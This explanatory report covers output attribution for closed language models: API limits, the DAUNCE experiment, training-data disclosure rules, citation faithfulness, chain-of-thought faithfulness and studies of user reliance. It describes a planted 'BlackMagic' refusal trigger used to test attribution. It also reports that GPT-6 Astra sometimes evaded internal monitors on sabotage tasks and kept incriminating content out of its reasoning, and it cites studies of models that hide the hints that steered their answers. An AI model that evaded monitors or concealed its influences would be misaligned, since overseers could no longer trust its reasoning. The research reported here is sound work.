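Even when an API returns log-probabilities, they are for the reply the model has just generated. ContextCite needs the probability of the original reply given a shortened prompt, but the model may generate a different reply to that prompt.

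A reasoning model poses a deeper problem. Let r be the hidden reasoning, x the prompt and y the answer. An API could return log p(y | x, r), but the probability of the answer given the prompt alone is

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r), summing over every possible reasoning text r

Suppose a model's reasoning settles on azithromycin in 60% of runs and amoxicillin in the rest, and the model then names that drug with probability 0.999. The overall probability of azithromycin is about 0.60, but a single run would show it as either 0.999 or 0.001. If we deleted the sentence about the allergy from the prompt and kept the reasoning, that probability would barely change, because the reasoning already contains the decision. Measuring the allergy's effect takes many runs with new reasoning each time, whether or not the API returns log-probabilities.

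OpenAI also tells developers to remove the settings that control how randomly a reasoning model picks its tokens. Users therefore cannot make the model always pick the most probable token, and have to compare many replies. The earlier example of a text-only method needed 12,000 replies for a 200-token prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each reply had 300 tokens and took 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the test would cost about $640. Three quarters of that would be for reasoning the user cannot read.

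OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning. Developers can request a summary and see how many tokens the reasoning took, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The API also returns the reasoning in encrypted form, so that a program can pass it back with the next message. From GPT-6.2 on, the API discards this reasoning if anyone has edited the text before it, such as a web page that an agent read. Deleting a whole item does not by itself have this effect. An analyst may therefore be able to test the influence of an entire page by deleting it and keeping the reasoning fixed, but not the influence of one sentence on the page.

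A chatbot app also puts the company's own system prompt before whatever the user types, and users can't test the effect of deleting a sentence they can't see. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. Developers who use an API write their own system prompts and can test them like any other text.

### Fine-tuning, fixed versions and training data

Fine-tuning lets outsiders change a closed model and observe the result, but OpenAI is withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the platform as winding down, and the company's list of retired features and models, as of November 18, 2026, gives the dates. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7. The same restriction has applied since July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will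 lose the ability to create new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as "Not supported" for that model as of October 24, 2026.

The same page lists a single snapshot of the model, a fixed version that OpenAI offers so that behaviour stays consistent. Without one, a change in the replies during an experiment could come from an update to the model. Older snapshots had a date in their names, but this one has the same undated name as the model.

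Providers also retire model snapshots. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Outsiders will then be unable to repeat an attribution experiment on it unless OpenAI keeps it running for them.

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial services do not disclose their pretraining data. They call attribution to training data "still largely unsolved" and count this secrecy as an obstacle in addition to the technical ones.

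Other companies offer different kinds of access. In 2025, Google's cloud platform offered log-probabilities and fine-tuning for some Gemini models. According to an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, log-probabilities were not yet available for Gemini through the interface that imitates OpenAI's, so access can depend on the interface. Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities in 2025, and customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an older, small model, through Amazon's cloud service. Companies change these options often, so they may be different in late 2026.

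### Which methods an outsider can run

The table applies OpenAI's rules of October and November 2026 to the methods from the earlier sections.

| Method | What it needs | Can an outside user run it on GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or substitution with text similarity | Prompts and replies | Yes, with many replies per prompt |
| ContextCite and log-probability versions of LIME and Shapley values | The probability of a chosen answer | No |
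| Saliency, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights | No |
| Attribution graphs over written reasoning | Weights and the full reasoning text | No |
| Influence functions, LoGra, TrackStar, LoRIF | Weights and training data | No |
| MAGIC and other unrolling methods | Weights, training data and the training record | No |
| Retraining tests and Data Shapley | Training data and the means to train | No |
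| DAUNCE on the user's own fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | No |

The documentation shows what OpenAI withholds, but not what outsiders would find with full access. Even for OLMo-3-7B, which researchers could access fully, influence scores matched the effects of retraining only weakly to moderately. If OpenAI released everything, the analyses in the seven rows marked "No" would become possible in principle, but some would still require enormous amounts of compute, and their accuracy on models of that size would still be unknown.

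### DAUNCE and the planted word

DAUNCE, in the last row, estimates influence from slightly changed copies of a model. In 2025, Pan and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They said this was, to their knowledge, the first data attribution on proprietary language models.

They took 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. In 500 of them, they inserted the word "BlackMagic" at a random position and replaced the correct answer with "Sorry, I can't assist with that." They then fine-tuned each model on all 5,000 examples through OpenAI's API, using the 500 altered ones to try to teach it to refuse any question that contained the word.

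Next they made 50 perturbed versions of the fine-tuned model, each based on a different random set of 512 training examples. In one setting, they fine-tuned the model further on each set. In the other, which they call strict black-box access, they left the model unchanged and used a program to search for a 50-token addition to the prompt that suited each set. This second setting was less strict than its name suggests, because they had fine-tuned the starting model themselves.

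For every version k, they used log-probabilities to compute the loss Lᵢ(k) on training example i and the loss Lⱼ(k) on query j. With K versions and average losses L̄ᵢ and L̄ⱼ, the attribution score is the covariance

score(i, j) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (Lᵢ(k) − L̄ᵢ)(Lⱼ(k) − L̄ⱼ), summing over the versions k

The score is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. The table gives invented losses for four versions. The query is a new question that contains "BlackMagic", followed by the refusal.

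| Version | Query | Planted example | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the planted example, the products of the deviations are 0.09, 0, 0.04 and 0.20. They add up to 0.33, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.11. The ordinary example scores about −0.003. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues divided the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses to get a correlation, which stops examples with widely varying losses from dominating the ranking. The correlation is 0.98 for the planted example and −0.13 for the ordinary one.

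When a query triggered the refusal, the top-ranked training examples consistently included planted ones. For other queries, the top examples resembled the query in meaning. Pan and colleagues show sampled queries with their top matches but give no success rate for the OpenAI models. One training example in ten was planted, so five picked at random would include at least one planted example 41% of the time. Including planted examples is therefore a fairly weak result. A text search for "BlackMagic" would have found all 500 planted examples.

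The design also makes it easier to detect the planted group than to rank its members. A random set of 512 examples typically contains about 51 planted ones, give or take six. Versions whose set contains more of them should become better at the refusal in general, so the losses on all 500 should move together. Each planted example appears in only about five of the 50 sets, which leaves little information for separating its effect from that of the other 499.

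The proof that links this covariance to the influence formula assumes that every example gets a random weight in a term that uses gradients, and it leaves out the selection of random subsets. OpenAI does not provide gradients, so the researchers dropped that term and relied on the subsets alone. They report that the term was small compared with the rest of the training signal. Random subsets probably work in a similar way, but the proof does not establish that.

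Pan and colleagues took their numerical evidence from models they had full access to. On an image classifier, restricting the method to what an API allows reduced its linear datamodeling score only slightly. The score was low to begin with, at 0.130 in a comparison of versions of the method, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.16 as the number of perturbed models grew.

Removal tests on two open language models also compared DAUNCE with LoGra. Each model was fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, then again without the highest-ranked ones. On mathematics questions, removing 500 to 3,000 of DAUNCE's highest-ranked examples hurt performance more than removing LoGra's. On following instructions, the two methods differed clearly only when more than 5,000 examples, a quarter of the data, were removed.

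The OpenAI experiment traced behaviour to examples the researchers had written or selected, not to OpenAI's pretraining data. They could have computed the loss on a newspaper article that OpenAI may have used in pretraining, but their 50 versions of the model differed only in the fine-tuning questions. A high covariance would show that those questions affected the model's loss on the article and its answer in similar ways, not that the model had learned the answer from the article.

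Outsiders are also losing the ability to repeat the experiment. As of June 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed shutdown dates of October 23, 2026 for GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions, and January 14, 2027 for the other two models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the notice date for these two was October 14, three months before the shutdown.

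### What the disclosure rules require

Training data is among the subjects AI developers disclose least about, according to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average overall score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the index had changed some of its questions and added companies.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 that requires developers to name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed data, user data and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The Act, as adopted, allowed the Commission to enforce these duties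 from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gave developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their datasets since January 1, 2026. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information.

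Summaries of this kind are not enough to compute one document's influence. The influence formula uses the document's gradient, and calculating that gradient requires the document's text and the model's weights. A list of domains might show that a company scraped a newspaper's website, but not whether a particular article remained after filtering, how many copies of it were left or when the model trained on it.

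A summary can still help answer coarser questions. If it names a public dataset, anyone can search that dataset for a passage. Wührl and colleagues treat dataset-level attribution as a prerequisite for attributing single outputs, and they note that a blanket licence can pay authors without anyone tracing individual answers. A writer who wants recognition as an expert needs finer attribution, because readers have to see who each claim came from.

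### Why companies keep this secret

A competitor can train a cheaper model on a better model's replies, which is called distillation. Reasoning text would help because it shows how to reach an answer step by step, and log-probabilities would help because they give the model's probabilities for alternative tokens. OpenAI's guide gives protection against distillation as a reason for removing reasoning when a customer switches to another model family. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as OpenAI's reason for showing reasoning only in summary. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models do provide the raw reasoning, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its hosted models will not do so for now.

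Publishing a whole training corpus would further spread the personal information contained in web text. A list of sources could also help an attacker decide where to plant misleading text for the next model.

Copyright gives companies a further reason to withhold their training data, since a searchable corpus would give authors evidence for a lawsuit. Wührl and colleagues cite cases of training on pirated works and paywalled articles, and observe that non-disclosure prevents authors from exercising their rights. AI companies, most of them American, argue that the US doctrine of fair use covers their practices, but this is unsettled even in the United States.

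These reasons do not all justify the same amount of secrecy. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the corpus, but hardly a reason to refuse to tell a publisher whether its own articles are in it. Fear of lawsuits explains why a company would refuse, but it is a weak argument for allowing the refusal. The risk of distillation seems a serious reason to withhold reasoning text from millions of customers, but a much weaker one to withhold it from a few auditors bound by contract.

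### Attribution inside the company

A company could let an auditor examine a model without publishing its weights or data. The company could run the influence calculations on its own computers and release only the results, such as the names of the most influential sources and their scores. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, for some evaluations.

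This would take far less computation for a narrow question than for a search of the whole corpus. Suppose a publisher asks only about its own archive of a million articles, cut to 512 tokens each, and the model has 110 billion parameters. At the speed measured in *dattri-LLM*, four processors would need about two days to score the articles and another two days to score a million random documents for comparison. A better test would be for the company to train a small model with and without the archive. This would measure the archive's effect directly, though the result might not carry over to the large model.

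An auditor would need to see the data records as well as the influence scores, because the influence formula gives a score to any text, even invented sentences like those about Astrobia. A high score for an article therefore does not prove that the model trained on it. The company could also plant examples in a short fine-tuning run, as Pan and colleagues did, so that the auditor could see whether the method finds them.

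Released results can leak data too. If the system returned the full text of every influential document, someone could recover much of the corpus by asking enough questions. Returning only source names and limiting the number of questions would reduce this risk but also make errors harder for outsiders to notice.

Different methods can rank the same documents very differently, so the auditor should also choose the method, the attribution target and the comparison documents before the company computes any scores. Otherwise the company could try several combinations and report the most convenient result.

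## How well substitute explanations hold up when tested

Most chatbot users see links to web pages, a summary of the model's reasoning or, for a few open models, a list of training documents that share wording with the answer, rather than influence scores. They can also edit a prompt and ask again. These substitutes take far less computation than full attribution, but each answers a narrower question.

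| Explanation | What it needs | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The training data | Does this wording appear in the training data? |
| Nearest-neighbour search | The training data | Which training documents resemble the prompt in meaning? |
| Citation | The answer and the cited page | Does the page support the claim? |
| Visible reasoning | The reasoning text | What did the model write on the way to its answer? |
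| Edited prompts | Text-only access and many replies | Does changing this fact change the answer? |
| Attribution graph | Weights and internal activations | Which internal features contributed to the next token? |

### Matching an answer against the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, about 29 times as many tokens as the TrackStar search covered.

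Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. Suppose an answer contains "amoxicillin is a penicillin and". The tool finds where this phrase would belong in the sorted list, which takes about 42 steps if each step halves the list. The corpus passage that matches the most text from the start of the phrase must be directly before or after that place. If the next entry begins "amoxicillin is a penicillin antibiotic", the match is "amoxicillin is a penicillin". The tool runs this search from every position in the answer at the same time.

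The tool then drops matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the longest and most unusual of the rest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, picking ten at random if there are more, and merges overlapping results. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the answer as the query. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance rating of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

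As with a BM25 search, a match shows only that the wording was present in the training data. It doesn't show that the document caused the answer, because the search never runs the model. The tool would highlight the same passages if a person had written the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes, or even as supporting evidence. A page may quote a sentence to refute it. The tool also shows only ten matching pages, even if a thousand state that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

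Word-for-word matching also misses documents that influenced an answer without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below the paper's own method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

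A nearest-neighbour search can find paraphrases. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that converts the user's prompt into an embedding and retrieves the training documents with the closest embeddings. Because ELIA searches with the prompt alone, it returns the same documents whether the model answers correctly or makes something up. ELIA explains a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model but searches Dolma, an OLMo training corpus. The OLMoTrace paper lists a different collection as OLMo-2's pretraining data, so some of the retrieved documents may never have been part of the model's training. Eidt and Feldhus describe the results as potential sources, and the method doesn't justify a stronger claim.

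### Does the cited page support the claim?

Many chatbots search the web or a document collection before they answer. The software adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish two properties of citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. For example, a model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write this from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this process post-rationalisation.

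Someone who only wants to verify that Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a correct citation, whether or not the model used that source to produce its answer. Faithfulness to the source matters more to a doctor who wants an answer based on the latest guideline. If the model answers from memory and cites the guideline only because the two agree, it may keep giving the old answer after the guideline changes.

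Correctness is the easier property to check, but it isn't guaranteed. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. Among the 11 leading commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked, and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the specific claim less often, from 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

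Raising the search limit from 2 to 150 tool calls lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the pages would not have noticed the unsupported claims.

The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A language model judged the claims and counted any it was uncertain about as unsupported. The software also treated each link as a citation for all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites different figures from two other benchmarks. On one, 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search were accurate. On the other, the best system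 scored 65% for citation quality. These tests used different questions and standards, so they do not establish a single error rate.

Checking each claim only against the link cited for it can also miss support elsewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a different link in the same answer. Other claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Some had no support in any returned page and may have come from the model's memory.

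### Did the model use the page it cites?

To test whether citations are faithful, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from a statement in an answer by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, and added them to documents that did not otherwise support the statement. They then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

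The last figure is hard to interpret because a passage that the model already cites may stay cited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control run without the planted words. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, but the control rate was 100%, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

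The control rate was zero for retrieved passages that the first answer had not cited. Planting four words moved the citation for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the dataset. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

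This shows that shared words can determine which passage a model cites. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, since the model may well have used the Ledger article in both runs.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that more directly by changing the fact. For example, if the passages gave a year as 1982, they changed it everywhere to 1957 and asked again. A model that then answered 1957 had used the passages, and one that still answered 1982 had used its memory. Of the claims they could classify, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

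These rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, presumably because the model is less likely to repeat an implausible date. The test measures how often the model answers from memory when memory conflicts with the passages. In ordinary use, the two usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

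Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims made from memory using software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, the checker told them apart about 53% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the fact that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That would explain why support checks fail on ordinary passages, but in this experiment the cited passages gave a different value from the claim, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result therefore seems to be partly due to a weak checker.

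Deleting one passage at a time, a simpler relative of ContextCite, distinguished the two kinds of claim 54% to 67% of the time. The best signal, which compared the probability of the disputed token with and without the passages, did so 79% of the time on average. It requires access to log-probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues point out that it detects whether the model could have answered from memory, which doesn't always mean that it did.

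### Do models mention what changed their answer?

A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. It may be a justification that the user asks for or the reasoning that many models write before they reply. Researchers usually test self-explanations by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

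Suppose a model recommends azithromycin but switches to amoxicillin when the prompt adds that a professor prefers amoxicillin. If the model then justifies the choice by saying patients tolerate amoxicillin well, the explanation may be true and plausible, but it omits the professor's preference, which changed the answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models prompts that included either a suggested answer or examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention these influences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models that write out long reasoning. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

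Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Of the six kinds, the reasoning least often acknowledged an earlier answer that the model could stay consistent with, at 35.5% across the models.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young separated the reasoning from the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested.

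| Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

A reader would find the hint in about a third of cases from the final answers alone, and in nearly nine tenths after also reading the reasoning. Both figures may be too high because a program searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "sequence", which can appear in a biology answer that has nothing to do with the hint. The cases also include mistakes the model might have made without any hint. Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, so the differences between models are more informative than any single rate.

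Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with two kinds of hints. Simple hints state the wrong answer outright, while complex hints require the model to work it out. A complex hint might say that the right option is the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4. The idea, from a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, is that a model cannot follow such a hint without doing the calculation in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it.

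All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often without mentioning them. Two open models followed hints without mentioning them 3 percentage points more often than chance, and GPT-5.5 did so 38 points more often. OpenAI gives developers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so part of the GPT-5.5 figure could come from hints that GPT-5.5 mentioned but the summaries left out. When the hints were complex, most models followed them without mentioning them at a rate close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always mentioned them in its reasoning.

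So visible reasoning is more useful for hard tasks than for easy ones, but many of the influences a user might worry about, such as flattery or a misleading remark in the prompt, require no calculation. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't solve the hint or because it was less inclined to use it.

How a cue reaches the model also affects whether its reasoning mentions the cue's influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's views, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent reads someone's email. Among answers that matched the user's views, every model's reasoning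 stated an intention to tailor the answer less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning also stated this intention less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw messages than when a summary stated them. Tests that put every hint in the user's message may therefore make agents look more transparent than they are.

OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *Safety overview* OpenAI published on September 3, 2026. This means that someone who reads Astra's reasoning is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The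 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests because they don't see Astra's full reasoning. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's reported architecture could eventually lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

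When a model's reasoning mentions an influence, the mention is useful evidence because the user can then test for that influence, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that the influence was absent.

### Changing one fact and asking again

An ordinary user can test whether a fact in the prompt affects the reply by changing only that fact and comparing the replies. This test doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. But replies vary from run to run, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the fact mattered.

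The user first decides what to count, such as replies that recommend amoxicillin. They then run the original and edited prompts the same number of times, each in a new chat with the memory feature off, so that earlier replies cannot affect later ones. If the counted answer has probability p with the original prompt and q with the edited one, the number of replies needed for each version is roughly

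n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 is a standard choice that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula gives too small a number for very large differences, so the first two rows of the table come from an exact calculation.

| Share of replies, original prompt | Share of replies, edited prompt | Replies needed per version |
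|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 2% | 60% | 11 |
| 60% | 30% | about 40 |
| 60% | 50% | about 385 |
| 60% | 55% | about 1,530 |

With seven replies per version, a count of seven against two would be convincing, but five against two would not. Halving the difference between p and q roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. A user can therefore detect whether a fact decides the answer, but would struggle to detect whether it shifts the answer slightly.

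A good choice of what to count greatly reduces the number of replies needed. In the antibiotic example (second and third rows of the table), where the edit deletes the allergy, counting amoxicillin requires 11 replies per version, while counting azithromycin requires about 40. The user has to choose what to count before looking at the replies, since picking the most striking difference afterwards would produce false alarms. Testing 20 irrelevant facts at the 5% level would also produce one false alarm on average.

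The larger of these two tests, with its 80 replies, would cost a developer a little over $4 at the price and reply length assumed earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone typing into a chat window would probably stop much sooner. If none of 20 replies to the edited prompt gives a different answer, the true rate of different answers could still be as high as about 14%.

Abbas and colleagues at first changed the facts in the passages but not in the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory. The user therefore has to change every mention of the fact, and the new value should be plausible. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered and original values and added that the source seemed wrong. A user should count such replies separately, because they show that the model detected the change.

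Several sentences from one reply are not separate samples either, because they depend on the same run. Khan and Bhuyan handled a similar problem by using the question, rather than the claim, as the unit of analysis in their statistics.

The result of editing a fact in a prompt applies only to that fact in that prompt. Like a deletion test, an edit can miss a fact's influence when other parts of the prompt support the same fact. Repeating the unedited prompt measures only how stable the answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

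### Tracing features inside the network

Developers and anyone else with a model's weights can try to trace an answer through the network with an attribution graph. These graphs connect features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers try to match to concepts such as "country names". They differ from Walker and Ewetz's graphs, described earlier, which connect pieces of text.

To find the features, researchers train a second, simpler network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce signals inside the model while using as few features as possible at a time. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

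Eidt and Feldhus built ELIA, which produces graphs of a model's features and the connections between them. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the graph shows features for article usage and country-related information in the early layers and for geographical knowledge in the late ones. They tested such graphs on a set of example prompts by switching off the features and connections that the graphs identified. This changed the probability of the output much more than switching off random ones, which is evidence that the graphs find parts of the network that affect the output.

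ELIA also has a language model describe each graph in words, and 45 of 46 statements in the overview descriptions passed a check against the data behind the graph. The check doesn't test whether the graph is complete, so a description that passes can still leave out whatever the graph is missing.

Attribution graphs can show that a model's explanation of its own reasoning is unfaithful. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph instead showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

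The same researchers wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only part of what the model did. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours of expert work. Better tools may have reduced this time since 2025, but each graph usually explains the choice of a single token, so explaining a whole reply would take many graphs.

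## What studies with users show about explanations and trust

An explanation can only improve a decision if people can use it in the time they are willing to spend. An expert may need hours to understand one attribution graph, and chatbot users rarely have that long. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions along with a language model's answers. Participants spent an average of between 50 and 90 seconds on each question, depending on what accompanied the answer.

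### Counting good and bad decisions

Most experiments record whether a participant's final answer matches the model's, because how much people say they trust a system doesn't show what they do with its answers. These experiments count the model's right and wrong answers separately, since the correct decision is to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept.

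Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users see them with or without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 79 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 85% |

With explanations, users make 79 correct decisions: they accept 76 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones. This total is slightly higher than without explanations, but users accept more right answers and also five more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, users are better off without explanations. For medical advice, accepting a wrong answer could easily do many times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

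At these acceptance rates, explanations increase the total number of correct decisions only if the model is right more than about 77% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, explanations would raise correct decisions from 85 to 91 in 100, but users would accept 85% of the wrong answers. So the more accurate a model is, the less its users' overall accuracy measures their ability to catch its errors.

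Trust can also change without any change in behaviour. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found this with *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and shows which ones the source papers support and what the answer leaves out. 26 NASA scientists and engineers each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars missions, one using PaperTrail and the other using an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source passages.

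Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

They ignored common words such as "the". If someone replaced 30 of a draft's 150 remaining words, the score would be 0.80. The average score was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that participants became more cautious but kept relying on the model's text to avoid a tiring task. But the score doesn't measure whether participants missed errors, because they may have left a sentence alone after checking it and finding it correct.

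### Experiments with earlier systems

Researchers found a pattern similar to the one in the invented example when they studied earlier AI systems. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations, such as highlighted words in a review. The advice improved people's decisions, but the explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

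Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can also reduce overreliance. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

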